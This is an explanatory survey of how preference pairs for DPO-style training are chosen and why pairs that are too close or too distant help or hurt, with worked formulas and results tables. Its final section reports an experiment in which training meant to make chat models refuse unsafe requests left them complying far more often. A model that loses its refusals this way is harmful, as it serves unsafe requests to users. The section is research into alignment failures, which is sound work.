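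Prasad and colleagues saw narrowing directly. Their models became so consistent that it was hard to find a response to reject, so they sampled eight more responses per problem at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. They also raised the share of votes a winning answer needed. A higher threshold removes uncertain labels, but an error that most samples share will still pass.

Other methods protect minority answers. While the majority answer is still changing, Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any answer that at least a quarter of the samples share. With this and two other safeguards, the Llama model averaged 29.2% accuracy, compared with 24.1% under plain majority voting. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) keeps the majority vote but gives extra credit for novel solutions.

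*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses the consensus rule for open-ended writing, rewarding responses to the same prompt for differing in meaning. Nonsense could also earn this reward, so a judge model separately assesses quality by comparing the responses in both orders.

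## Choosing among scored pairs: a large quality gap at a small distance

A reward model can score sixteen responses in sixteen passes, and subtracting the scores gives a reward margin for each of the 120 pairs. With these margins, a developer no longer needs distance to guess which pairs differ in quality. The usual rule ignores distance and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Several researchers argue that distance still matters. Between two pairs with the same margin, they would train on the one whose responses are closer together. DPO trains the model on every difference within a pair, so the model learns fewer unintended things from a pair whose responses differ in little besides quality.

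### How a small difference in style becomes a habit

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent of each other:

π(y) ∝ [π₊(y) / π₋(y)]^(1/β) · π₀(y).

Here π₊(y) is the probability that a chosen response is y, π₋(y) is the probability that a rejected response is y, and π₀ is the reference model. The result holds whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Developers often set β to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power, so slight differences between the chosen and rejected responses can have large effects.

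Suppose that 60% of the chosen responses use bullet points, compared with 50% of the rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's own answers. If bullet points are unrelated to everything else in a response, then with β = 0.1 the odds that the trained model uses them are (0.6/0.5)¹⁰ to (0.4/0.5)¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 0.11. It would use them 98% of the time, compared with 60% if β were 1. Real training runs stop long before they reach the minimum of the loss, but they move towards it.

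A difference has this effect only if it is consistent across pairs. If bullet points are equally common among chosen and rejected responses, the ratio is 1 and the model's use of them doesn't change, even if many individual pairs differ. Two samples from one model differ in style mostly at random, so their differences add noise but little bias, unless the judge prefers one style. But if all the chosen responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, every habit that distinguishes the two models becomes a consistent difference.

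### Revising a response instead of choosing one

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make close pairs instead of searching for them. In their method, contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), GPT-4 Turbo lightly revises an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The original becomes the rejected response and the revision becomes the chosen one. Nobody compares the two, so the label rests on the assumption that the revision is an improvement.

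In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama's answer says at one point that only two are in Paris. The revision corrects this, but it also adds a remark about the city's reputation for food and drops Llama's closing question. Even a pair meant to show a minimal change therefore contains superficial differences. If GPT-4 Turbo adds such remarks to most answers, this difference is consistent across pairs.

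The researchers trained Llama on this dataset and on the three others whose distances they had measured. They tested the trained models on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, using the question sets released in June and August 2024. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June set and 40.5% on the August set.

They also wrote new training objectives. DPO's loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable. Anchored preference optimization (APO) controls the two responses separately. Its APO-zero version has the loss

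L = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected)), with r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The APO-down version pushes both down, the rejected one further. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues intend it for pairs whose chosen response is worse than what the model already writes.

The table shows changes from the starting score, in points. Each run lasted 18 epochs, and the researchers tested the model after every epoch. "Best" is the highest of the 18 results and "average" is their mean.

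| Pairs | Objective | Best, June | Average, June | Best, August | Average, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and a light revision of it | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| Llama's answer and a light revision of it | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| Two answers from Llama | APO-down | +3.65 | +1.60 | +4.25 | +3.06 |
| Two answers from Llama | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
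| Two answers from other models | DPO | +1.10 | −0.74 | +4.30 | +2.85 |
| An answer from Llama and one from GPT-4 Turbo | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 7.65 points, which closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. But this gain comes from the best of 18 scores on the test questions themselves, and scores typically varied by 1 to 2 points from one epoch to the next. Averaging over the epochs gives a fairer estimate of the benefit. With the best objective for each, the revisions beat Llama's own pairs by an average of 1.3 points on both sets of questions.

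With plain DPO, the revisions lost this advantage, doing worse than Llama's own pairs on the June questions and about the same on the August ones. With APO-down, they lowered the June score by 5.22 points on average. The revisions again beat Llama's own pairs with a paired version of Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which, like APO-zero, pushes up the chosen response. They changed the score by an average of 0.79 points in June and 2.92 in August, compared with −0.51 and 1.13 for Llama's own pairs. Light revisions therefore seem to be good data for objectives that raise the probability of the chosen response, but these results give no reason to use them with ordinary DPO.

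Which pairs work best also depends on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama's own pairs produced the largest gain, 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for the revisions under APO-zero.

### Good answers that made the model worse

The last row of the table is more informative about distance. Its chosen responses are GPT-4 Turbo's own answers to the prompts, written without trying to stay close to Llama's. DPO on these pairs made Llama worse at every epoch, but supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, raised its best score by 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August. The answers were therefore useful, and the damage came from contrasting them with Llama's.

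D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the revised and unrevised pairs to contrast. In their plots, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses changed in much the same way during training on both datasets, but the test scores moved in opposite directions. The loss fell on both datasets because DPO and APO can reduce it using any difference between the responses.

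But distance alone can't explain the results. The pairs from other models had less wording in common than the unrevised GPT-4 Turbo pairs, yet DPO on them still improved the best score. Either model could supply the better response in those pairs, whereas GPT-4 Turbo supplied every chosen response in the harmful dataset. This fits the bullet-point calculation, in which a difference does damage because it is consistent.

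Besides changing the distance, revising a response keeps part of Llama's own text in the chosen response, which may make that response easier for Llama to learn. The paper doesn't separate this effect from the effect of having fewer superficial differences.

### The distance-calibrated reward margin

Most developers choose among responses they already have. For this, Huang and Goyal propose the distance-calibrated reward margin:

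DCRM = (σ(m) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1),

where m is the reward margin, e is the edit distance in tokens, and p is the log-probability difference. Subtracting 0.5 gives a tie a score of 0, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero.

The table applies the formula to three invented pairs.

| Pair | Reward margin | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | σ(m) − 0.5 | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
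| Close | 2 | 100 | 20 | 0.381 | 0.0031 |
| Distant | 3 | 500 | 100 | 0.453 | 0.0008 |
| Nearly identical | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.0071 |

Of the first two pairs, the largest-margin rule selects the distant one and DCRM selects the close one. No margin would be large enough for DCRM to select the distant pair, because the numerator can't exceed 0.5, which limits that pair's score to 0.5/601, or about 0.0008.

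The third pair shows a weakness of dividing by distance. Its DCRM is more than twice that of the close pair, but at such a small quality gap nearly half of all labels are wrong. Dividing by a small distance also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives two equally good responses a margin of 0.5, the pair's DCRM is about ten times as high at a total distance of 50 as at 500. A developer can reduce both problems by first discarding pairs below a minimum margin and then taking the closest of the rest.

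The formula also depends on the scale of the reward model. Huang and Goyal used ArmoRM, which gives average margins of about 0.01 to 0.04 in their datasets. For margins this small, σ(m) − 0.5 is almost exactly m/4, so doubling the margin raises a pair's score as much as halving the distance. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, plotted the scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts. The standard deviations were 0.004 and 0.010 under ArmoRM, but 3.7 and 5.4 under another reward model, Skywork. On Skywork's scale, margins of 5 and 10 give numerators of 0.493 and 0.49995, which are so nearly equal that DCRM would favor the closer pair. Scores from a different reward model should therefore be rescaled first.

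### Three ways of pairing responses

Huang and Goyal compared three types of dataset, all built on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback:

- Same source: sample five responses from one model and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.
- Different sources: take one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B, and let the reward model choose the better one.
- Fixed preference: take the same pairs, but always label Gemma's response as chosen, because Gemma is the stronger model.

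They trained three small models on each type with DPO. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which had a length-controlled win rate of 12.57% on AlpacaEval before training. Total distance is the edit distance plus the log-probability difference.

| Pairs | Total distance | Reward margin (× 100) | DCRM (× 100,000) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2's own responses | 459 | 2.82 | 4.54 | 22.36 |
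| Llama-3-8B's responses | 501 | 2.01 | 1.82 | 19.59 |
| Gemma's responses | 462 | 1.70 | 2.87 | 15.89 |
| Mistral's responses | 685 | 2.13 | 1.59 | 15.49 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model decides | 768 | 2.03 | 1.13 | 14.13 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 768 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 13.26 |

The order by DCRM is close to the order by win rate, except that Llama-3-8B's responses did better than expected from their DCRM. The last two rows contain the same pairs and differ only in the labels, so distance did not contribute to the lower win rate of the fixed labels. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder chat prompts, the fixed labels lowered the win rate from 10.55% to 6.68%, which is below the 8.90% that LLaMA-2 scored before training.

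For LLaMA-3.2-1B, the paper gives two AlpacaEval results for the fixed labels: 10.31% in the main table, well below the starting 14.15%, and 17.79% in the appendix. The appendix lists 10.31% for a different dataset, which suggests a copying error in the main table. The claim that fixed labels leave a model worse than before training is therefore less certain than the paper's text implies, at least on AlpacaEval.

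Across all their training sets, Huang and Goyal report a correlation of 0.59 between average DCRM and the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for log-probability difference, and 0.43 for reward margin. As the theory predicts, improvement was larger with small distances and with large margins. But DCRM's correlation is only slightly stronger than that of log-probability difference alone. The correlations draw on 13 ways of building a dataset, and even if all 13 were available for all three models, the standard error of a correlation of 0.59 would be about 0.1. DCRM's correlation with improvement was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests conversations over several turns.

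### Same source or the model's own writing?

Pairs from the same source are often also on-policy, so the two properties are easy to confuse. LLaMA-2's own responses had the highest DCRM and gave the best result, but that might be because the model learns best from text it could have written itself. Gemma's responses were almost as close together as LLaMA-2's, at total distances of 462 and 459, but training on them gave a win rate 6.5 points lower. Something other than distance must explain that difference, and it could be either the smaller margin or the fact that Gemma's responses were off-policy.

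LLaMA-3.2-1B did better when trained on other models' pairs than on its own, even though its own had about twice the DCRM. Its win rate was 27.81% with pairs from Llama-3-8B, 24.57% with pairs from Gemma, and 22.80% with its own. So neither on-policy pairs nor a higher DCRM guaranteed a better result. This is probably because a model with 1 billion parameters writes worse answers than one with 8 or 9 billion, so even its best response is a modest example to learn from.

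DCRM's formula is also slightly confounded, because it uses log-probabilities from the model being trained, and LLaMA-2's own samples are closer on that measure than the other models' samples. The correlation of 0.59 therefore combines the effects of closeness, the source of the text and the quality of the source model, so we can't use it to determine how much closeness matters. Measuring that requires changing the rule for choosing pairs while keeping the pool of responses the same.

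### What distance adds to the reward margin

Huang and Goyal also ran this comparison. Their best-of-N² method scores every pair among the sampled responses and selects the pair with the highest DCRM. Each cell in the table gives the win rate after training on the largest-margin pairs, followed by the win rate after training on the highest-DCRM pairs from the same pool.

| Pool of responses | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2B |
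|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 22.36 → 22.41 | 22.80 → 24.77 | 27.03 → 28.08 |
| Mistral's | 15.49 → 17.42 | 19.43 → 21.73 | 22.96 → 26.71 |
| Two other models' | 16.20 → 16.82 | 21.72 → 24.53 | 24.41 → 26.14 |

Taking distance into account helped in all nine comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. This is the best evidence for close pairs, because both sides of each comparison used the same prompts, responses and reward model. The size of any single gain is uncertain, since AlpacaEval has only 805 questions.

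The paper's main results show larger gains for pools from two models, such as a rise in win rate from 14.13 to 16.82 for LLaMA-2. But the 14.13 baseline used only one response from each model, so there was no choice of pair. Choosing the pair with the largest quality margin from the bigger pool raised the win rate to 16.20, so only 0.62 of the 2.69 points came from taking distance into account.

DCRM didn't improve LLaMA-2 by making its answers shorter, even though short responses tend to have small edit distances. When the pairs came from the model's own responses, its answers on AlpacaEval had an average length of 1,561 under DCRM and 1,530 under the largest-margin rule. On GSM8K, a set of math problems with checkable answers, training on the largest-margin pairs lowered LLaMA-2's accuracy from 23.28% to 21.51%, while training on the DCRM pairs left it almost unchanged at 23.35%.

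An ablation on LLaMA-2's own responses shows what each part of the formula contributes.

| Rule for choosing the pair | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reward margin | 22.36 | 16.67 |
| Full DCRM | 22.41 | 16.07 |
| DCRM without log-probability difference | 22.10 | 15.62 |
| DCRM without edit distance | 24.04 | 14.61 |
| DCRM without reward margin | 14.81 | 12.97 |

Choosing a close pair helps only if the two responses also differ in quality. Without the reward margin, the rule takes the closest pair regardless of quality, and most of the benefit of training disappears.

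The results for edit distance are harder to interpret. In one LLaMA-2 setting, dropping it gave the best AlpacaEval score in the table and nearly the worst Arena-Hard score. DCRM also improved least over the largest-margin rule in that setting, possibly because LLaMA-2's responses are already similar to one another. In the other two LLaMA-2 settings, dropping edit distance changed the AlpacaEval win rate from 17.42 to 17.13 and from 16.82 to 17.54. Either distance measure alone seems to work about as well as both together. Edit distance is more convenient when the reward scores already exist, because it doesn't need another pass through the model.

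### How low the rejected response should score

The largest-margin rule also scales poorly with the number of samples. Xiao and colleagues sampled up to 200 responses per prompt from four models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. When they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, more samples generally did not help, and they hurt Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

To find out why, the researchers picked seven responses to each prompt by their position in the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 for different rejected responses when the chosen response is the highest-scoring one.

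| Score of the rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
| Mean | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
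| 2 standard deviations above | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |

All four models did best when the rejected response was one whose score was two standard deviations below the mean. Using the lowest-scoring response instead gave the largest margin but made Llama instruct 5 points worse and Mistral instruct 0.7 points worse. Very small margins did much more harm, which is a second reason to set a minimum margin before looking for close pairs.

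According to Xiao and colleagues, training on the highest- and lowest-scored responses may lead to overfitting, since these pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. The worst of 200 samples may often be a broken response that the model can tell apart from the best one without learning anything useful. If such responses are unusually far from the rest, a distance term would avoid them, but the paper doesn't measure distance.

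The problem hardly arises with few samples. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 averages about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of five only about 1.2. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend taking the chosen response from all the samples and the rejected response from only five of them. Huang and Goyal's pools had five responses per model, so their largest-margin baseline probably didn't have this problem.

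### Does the chosen response matter most?

Pan and colleagues argue that developers should focus mainly on the quality of the chosen response. Performance rose consistently when they improved the chosen responses and kept the rejected ones fixed, but it changed little when they varied only the quality of the rejected ones. It also rose when they improved both and left the quality gap unchanged. In their view, pairs with a large gap work well mainly because the chosen response tends to be good.

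The formula for the DPO minimum makes this plausible. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π₋ and π₀ cancel, and the trained model reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses. Changing the rejected responses makes little difference if the change affects only texts that are rare among the chosen ones.

The experiments by Xiao and colleagues partly agree. For Llama instruct, moving the chosen response from the mean to the maximum raised the win rate by 9.3 points, with the rejected response held at two standard deviations below the mean. Moving the rejected response from the mean down to that level, with the chosen one at the maximum, added only 0.4 points. For Mistral instruct, the same two changes added 9.4 and 5.3 points. The chosen response mattered more for both models, but the rejected one also had a substantial effect for Mistral.

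The unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answers are the clearest counterexample. They were probably much better than Llama's own, but DPO still made Llama worse. The DPO formula suggests that this happened because the experiment used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio of the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities to the tenth power. The trained model then exaggerates whatever sets the chosen responses apart instead of reproducing them. Good training data needs good chosen responses, but training on such pairs can still make a model worse.

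DCRM accounts for the difference between two responses' scores, but not for how high the scores are. A close pair of mediocre responses can therefore have a higher DCRM than a pair containing the best response available. There is limited room for this with five samples, but it could happen often with 200. To avoid it, a developer could take one of the highest-scoring responses as the chosen response and use distance only to select the rejected one.

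### Right and wrong solutions with the same wording

Mathematics problems suit close pairs particularly well, because a program can check the final answer and the label remains reliable however similar the solutions are. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, use this in a method called PCPO. (They are not the team that built translation pairs from minimum Bayes risk.) For each problem, the method works as follows:

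1. Sample 16 solutions and separate them into right and wrong by the final answer.
2. For each wrong solution, keep the eight right solutions with the smallest edit distance, or all of them if there are fewer than eight.
3. Match the tokens that each wrong solution has in common with each of these right ones, and compute a consistency score for every match.
4. Pair the wrong solution with the right solution that has the highest total score.

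If a shared token has probability p in the right solution and q in the wrong one, given the text before it, its consistency score is

c = exp(−|log p − log q|),

which is the smaller probability divided by the larger. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 0.67. The score of the pair is the sum of c over all matched tokens, divided by the length of the wrong solution. If 80 of its 100 tokens have a match and c averages 0.95, the pair scores 0.76. The measure is therefore mostly the share of wording in common, with a deduction where the same word was more predictable in one solution than in the other.

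In one of the paper's examples, a customer gets 15% off purchases of $264. Two wrong solutions put the discount at $45 instead of $39.60, and two right solutions are each worded almost the same as one of the wrong ones. Pairs with matching wording score 0.79, while mismatched pairs score 0.53 and 0.56. The method selects the matching pairs, which leave little to learn except the correct discount.

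The table compares three ways of choosing pairs, each used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for two rounds with the ordinary DPO loss. IRPO (iterative reasoning preference optimization) pairs right solutions with wrong ones without regard to similarity. ScPO, the self-consistency method of Prasad and colleagues, uses majority voting to pick the chosen solution.

| How the pairs were chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
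|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO | 81.7 | 30.0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| ScPO | 81.3 | 31.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| PCPO | 81.9 | 31.8 | 9.3 | 7.5 |

PCPO led on every test, but mostly by small margins. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a lead of 0.2 points is two or three problems. AMC 2023 has 40, so the lead over ScPO on that test is one problem. The paper's larger headline gains come partly from a different loss, which gives more weight to high-scoring pairs and adds a term that raises the probability of the chosen solution. With that loss, PCPO reached 82.8% on GSM8K.

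It is also unclear whether the token probabilities are necessary. Yang and colleagues found that the correct solution their score selected was the nearest by edit distance in 50.2% of cases, and among the nearest five in 95.4%. The paper doesn't test training on the nearest solution every time, which would have shown what the probabilities add. Building the pairs increased the total computation by about 15%.

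### Training only on the corrected words

A developer can go further and train the model to imitate only the corrected words in a response. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on instructions about how a model should reason, such as reasoning in Chinese or without commas. An editor, either a short program or GPT-5, finds the first place where the model breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the editor makes another correction if necessary. The average correction is shorter than two tokens.

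The table shows how often Qwen3-32B then followed such instructions, and its accuracy on olympiad problems that weren't part of the training.

| Training | Followed the instruction (%) | Olympiad problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 61 |
| Imitate the whole corrected text | 40 | 61 |
| Imitate only the corrections | 87 | 57 |
| Imitate only the corrections, with new ones made during training | 97 | 59 |
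| Imitate complete answers from GPT-5 | 92 | 43 |

The second and third rows use the same texts, but concentrating on the corrections more than doubled compliance. Complete answers from a stronger model taught the instruction almost as well as the best method but lowered mathematical accuracy by 18 points. GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers had a similar effect on Llama.

The experiment trains the model to imitate the corrections, without rejected responses to form preference pairs, and Yakovleva and colleagues leave a DPO version to future work. The result supports the idea that training should focus on the differences that matter, but it may not carry over to DPO, because in CLAIR, whether close pairs were an advantage depended on the choice between DPO and APO-zero.

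### Why this doesn't contradict the advice on unlabelled pairs

REAL favours distant pairs and DCRM favours close ones, but REAL has no estimate of the quality gap. Suppose that the difference between two responses has a part g that affects quality and a part s that doesn't, at right angles to each other in some embedding. The distance d then satisfies

d² = g² + s².

The table shows three invented pairs, with g on the Bradley-Terry scale.

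| Pair | Quality gap g | Other differences s | Distance d | Label names the better response | g/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5.0 | 95% | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 12 | 12.4 | 95% | 0.24 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 62% | 0.45 |

Before anyone scores the responses, a developer knows only the distance d. The quality gap can't be larger than d, so pair C must have a small gap and an unreliable label, and it makes sense to avoid it. A developer who chose the most distant pair would pick B, although its label is no more reliable than A's. This fits the results on Reddit answers, where avoiding the most similar pair helped more than finding the least similar one.

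Before scoring, a large d counts in a pair's favour because it suggests a large quality gap. Once a reward model has estimated the gap g, the developer no longer needs that hint, and a larger d at the same g counts against the pair. Pairs A and B have the same gap, so the extra distance in B comes entirely from other differences, and A is the better pair to train on.

An estimate of the size of the quality gap changes the advice, but a label alone doesn't provide one. The pairs in HH-RLHF already had labels when Zhang and colleagues sorted them by similarity, and the dissimilar half still seemed slightly better to train on. Those labels recorded only which response was better, so distance could still carry some information about the size of the gap.

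However, the two kinds of advice can conflict within one pipeline. A developer who discards close pairs before labelling will also discard those with a large quality gap, such as two answers that differ only in naming Canberra or Sydney. If a reward model scores every response, all the margins are known and nothing needs to be discarded first. Human labellers can't judge every pair, and the close pairs with large gaps will be hard to find among the many with small ones. It may then be cheaper to have someone correct a response than to search for a pair that already differs in the right way.

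## When the two responses are too similar to train on

Even when a preference pair is labeled correctly, training on it with DPO can lower the loss while making the chosen response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and trace it to pairs whose responses the model represents similarly. If they are right, developers who search for close pairs may be collecting the ones that cause this problem.

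Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −45 and that of the rejected response from −42 to −60. The difference grows from 2 to 15, and with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24, even though the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response.

When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it, because probabilities add up to 1. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses also dropped on a test set.

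### How one training step can lower both responses

Let g(a) be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and let g(b) be the gradient for the rejected response. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g(a) − g(b). The two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

chosen: ‖g(a)‖² − g(a)·g(b),

rejected: g(a)·g(b) − ‖g(b)‖².

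The term g(a)·g(b) measures how much the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way. Lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one by that amount. If g(a) has length 1, g(b) has length 2 and their cosine is 0.9, the inner product is 1.8. The chosen response changes by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the rejected one by 1.8 − 4 = −2.2. Both fall, but the difference between them grows by 1.4.

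A small DPO step can lower the probability of the chosen response only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. If the two gradients have the same length, their inner product is at most ‖g(a)‖², where g(a) is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, so the step can't lower that probability however similar the responses are. The rejected response tends to have the longer gradient when it is the longer text or the less probable one. Developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses before DPO, which probably makes the imbalance worse because the gradient shrinks as a response becomes more probable.

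### Why training on "No" over "Never" can raise "Yes"

A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of a hidden state h and that token's vector. The token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. When the two answers are single tokens, DPO moves h in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors share, and any token whose vector aligns with the remainder gets a higher score.

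Here is an invented case with three tokens. The first coordinate stands for how negative the word is, and the second for how ordinary it is as a reply:

- No = (2, 1)
- Never = (3, 0)
- Yes = (−2, 1)

No minus Never is (−1, 1). Both words are negative, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the negation and leaves a vector that points slightly away from it. Each time this vector is added to h, the score of No falls by 1, the score of Never falls by 3, and the score of Yes rises by 3. The table starts from h = (1, 5) and uses β = 0.1.

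| Steps | No | Never | Yes | Log-probability of No | Log-probability of Never | Difference | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | −0.04 | −4.04 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 49.9% | −0.69 | −6.69 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% | −4.02 | −12.02 | 8 | 0.51 |

The loss improves at every step, and the model ends up saying yes.

This case keeps the token vectors fixed. Real training changes them too, which pushes the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the token vectors change and h stays fixed, the chosen token never becomes less likely. This counts against Ren and Sutherland's explanation that pushing down the rejected token shifts its probability to tokens that are already likely. That effect exists, but in the simple model Razin and colleagues studied, the upward push on the chosen token outweighs it.

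The same reversal occurs in real models. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned three models to give the chosen one-token answer, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the chosen token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Words of different meaning that gained |
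|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The probability that the chosen word lost went to variants of it, such as "yes" in lower case, when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but much of it went to words that meant something else when the tokens had similar meanings. The largest fall in the table, for Llama-3-8B, was benign, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm.

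Earlier papers had attributed displacement to training on many examples at once, to the use of small models or to the initial fine-tuning. In these experiments, displacement occurred even when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a single prompt, and the results were similar when they skipped the initial fine-tuning.

### The CHES score

Longer responses add another source of displacement. Lowering a token in the rejected response also lowers it wherever the hidden state is similar, including inside the chosen response. Razin and colleagues derive a sum over all pairs of positions in the two responses. Each inner product of hidden states in this sum has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. The coefficients turned out to be mostly positive, so the researchers set them all to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding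 similarity (CHES) score:

CHES(a, b) = H(a)·H(b) − ‖H(a)‖².

Here H(a) is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H(b) is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means the two responses are more similar. The formula takes the gradient expression for the chosen response, reverses its sign, and replaces the gradients with summed hidden states, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability.

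CHES differs from cosine similarity in two ways that matter for selecting pairs. It depends on which response is preferred, so a developer can compute it only after labelling. (Adding the scores for both orders gives −‖H(a) − H(b)‖², the negative squared distance.) It also depends on the size of each response's summed hidden states, which grows with the number of tokens. The table assumes that each response's average hidden state has norm 1 and that the cosine between the two averages is 0.9.

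| Tokens in the chosen response | Tokens in the rejected response | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −1,000 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 8,000 | −0.1 |
| 200 | 100 | −22,000 | −0.1 |

The cosine is the same in every row, but the raw score ranges from strongly negative to strongly positive. Discarding pairs with high raw scores would mostly remove pairs whose rejected response is longer. Razin and colleagues noticed this in their data and filtered with a normalised version of the score, which divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

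Normalised CHES compares averages, as the cosine in *REAL* does. If all the averages have the same magnitude, the two measures rank pairs identically. *REAL* leaves out the prompt, so its values would differ somewhat, but a developer who avoids the most similar pairs by its cosine will probably also avoid many of the pairs that normalised CHES flags.

### Which pairs lower the chosen response

Several earlier papers had attributed training problems to similar pairs, but they measured similarity in different ways, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. Razin and colleagues compared three measures on UltraFeedback. They ranked the pairs by each measure and took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, from least to most similar. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group with DPO.

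Ranking the groups by CHES score matched the outcome perfectly for every model. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. Neither length-adjusted edit distance nor the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states was a useful predictor. When the researchers grouped pairs by these two measures, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group. The pattern was similar on a second dataset and with IPO, a variant of DPO.

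This is fairly good news for DCRM and PCPO, which favor pairs with small edit distances. Similar wording alone did not lower the chosen response's probability. The gradient calculation suggests this is because two responses with nearly the same wording also tend to have similar lengths and probabilities, so neither gradient is much larger than the other.

However, length may explain part of CHES's success. This test used the raw score, and the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. Neither of the other measures depends on which response is longer. Ranking the pairs by difference in length alone would have shown how much the hidden states add.

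### How training to refuse made Llama comply

The paper's best-known result comes from an attempt by Razin and colleagues to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two responses per prompt from the model being trained. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties, then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts.

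The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Both models also refused less often on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall.

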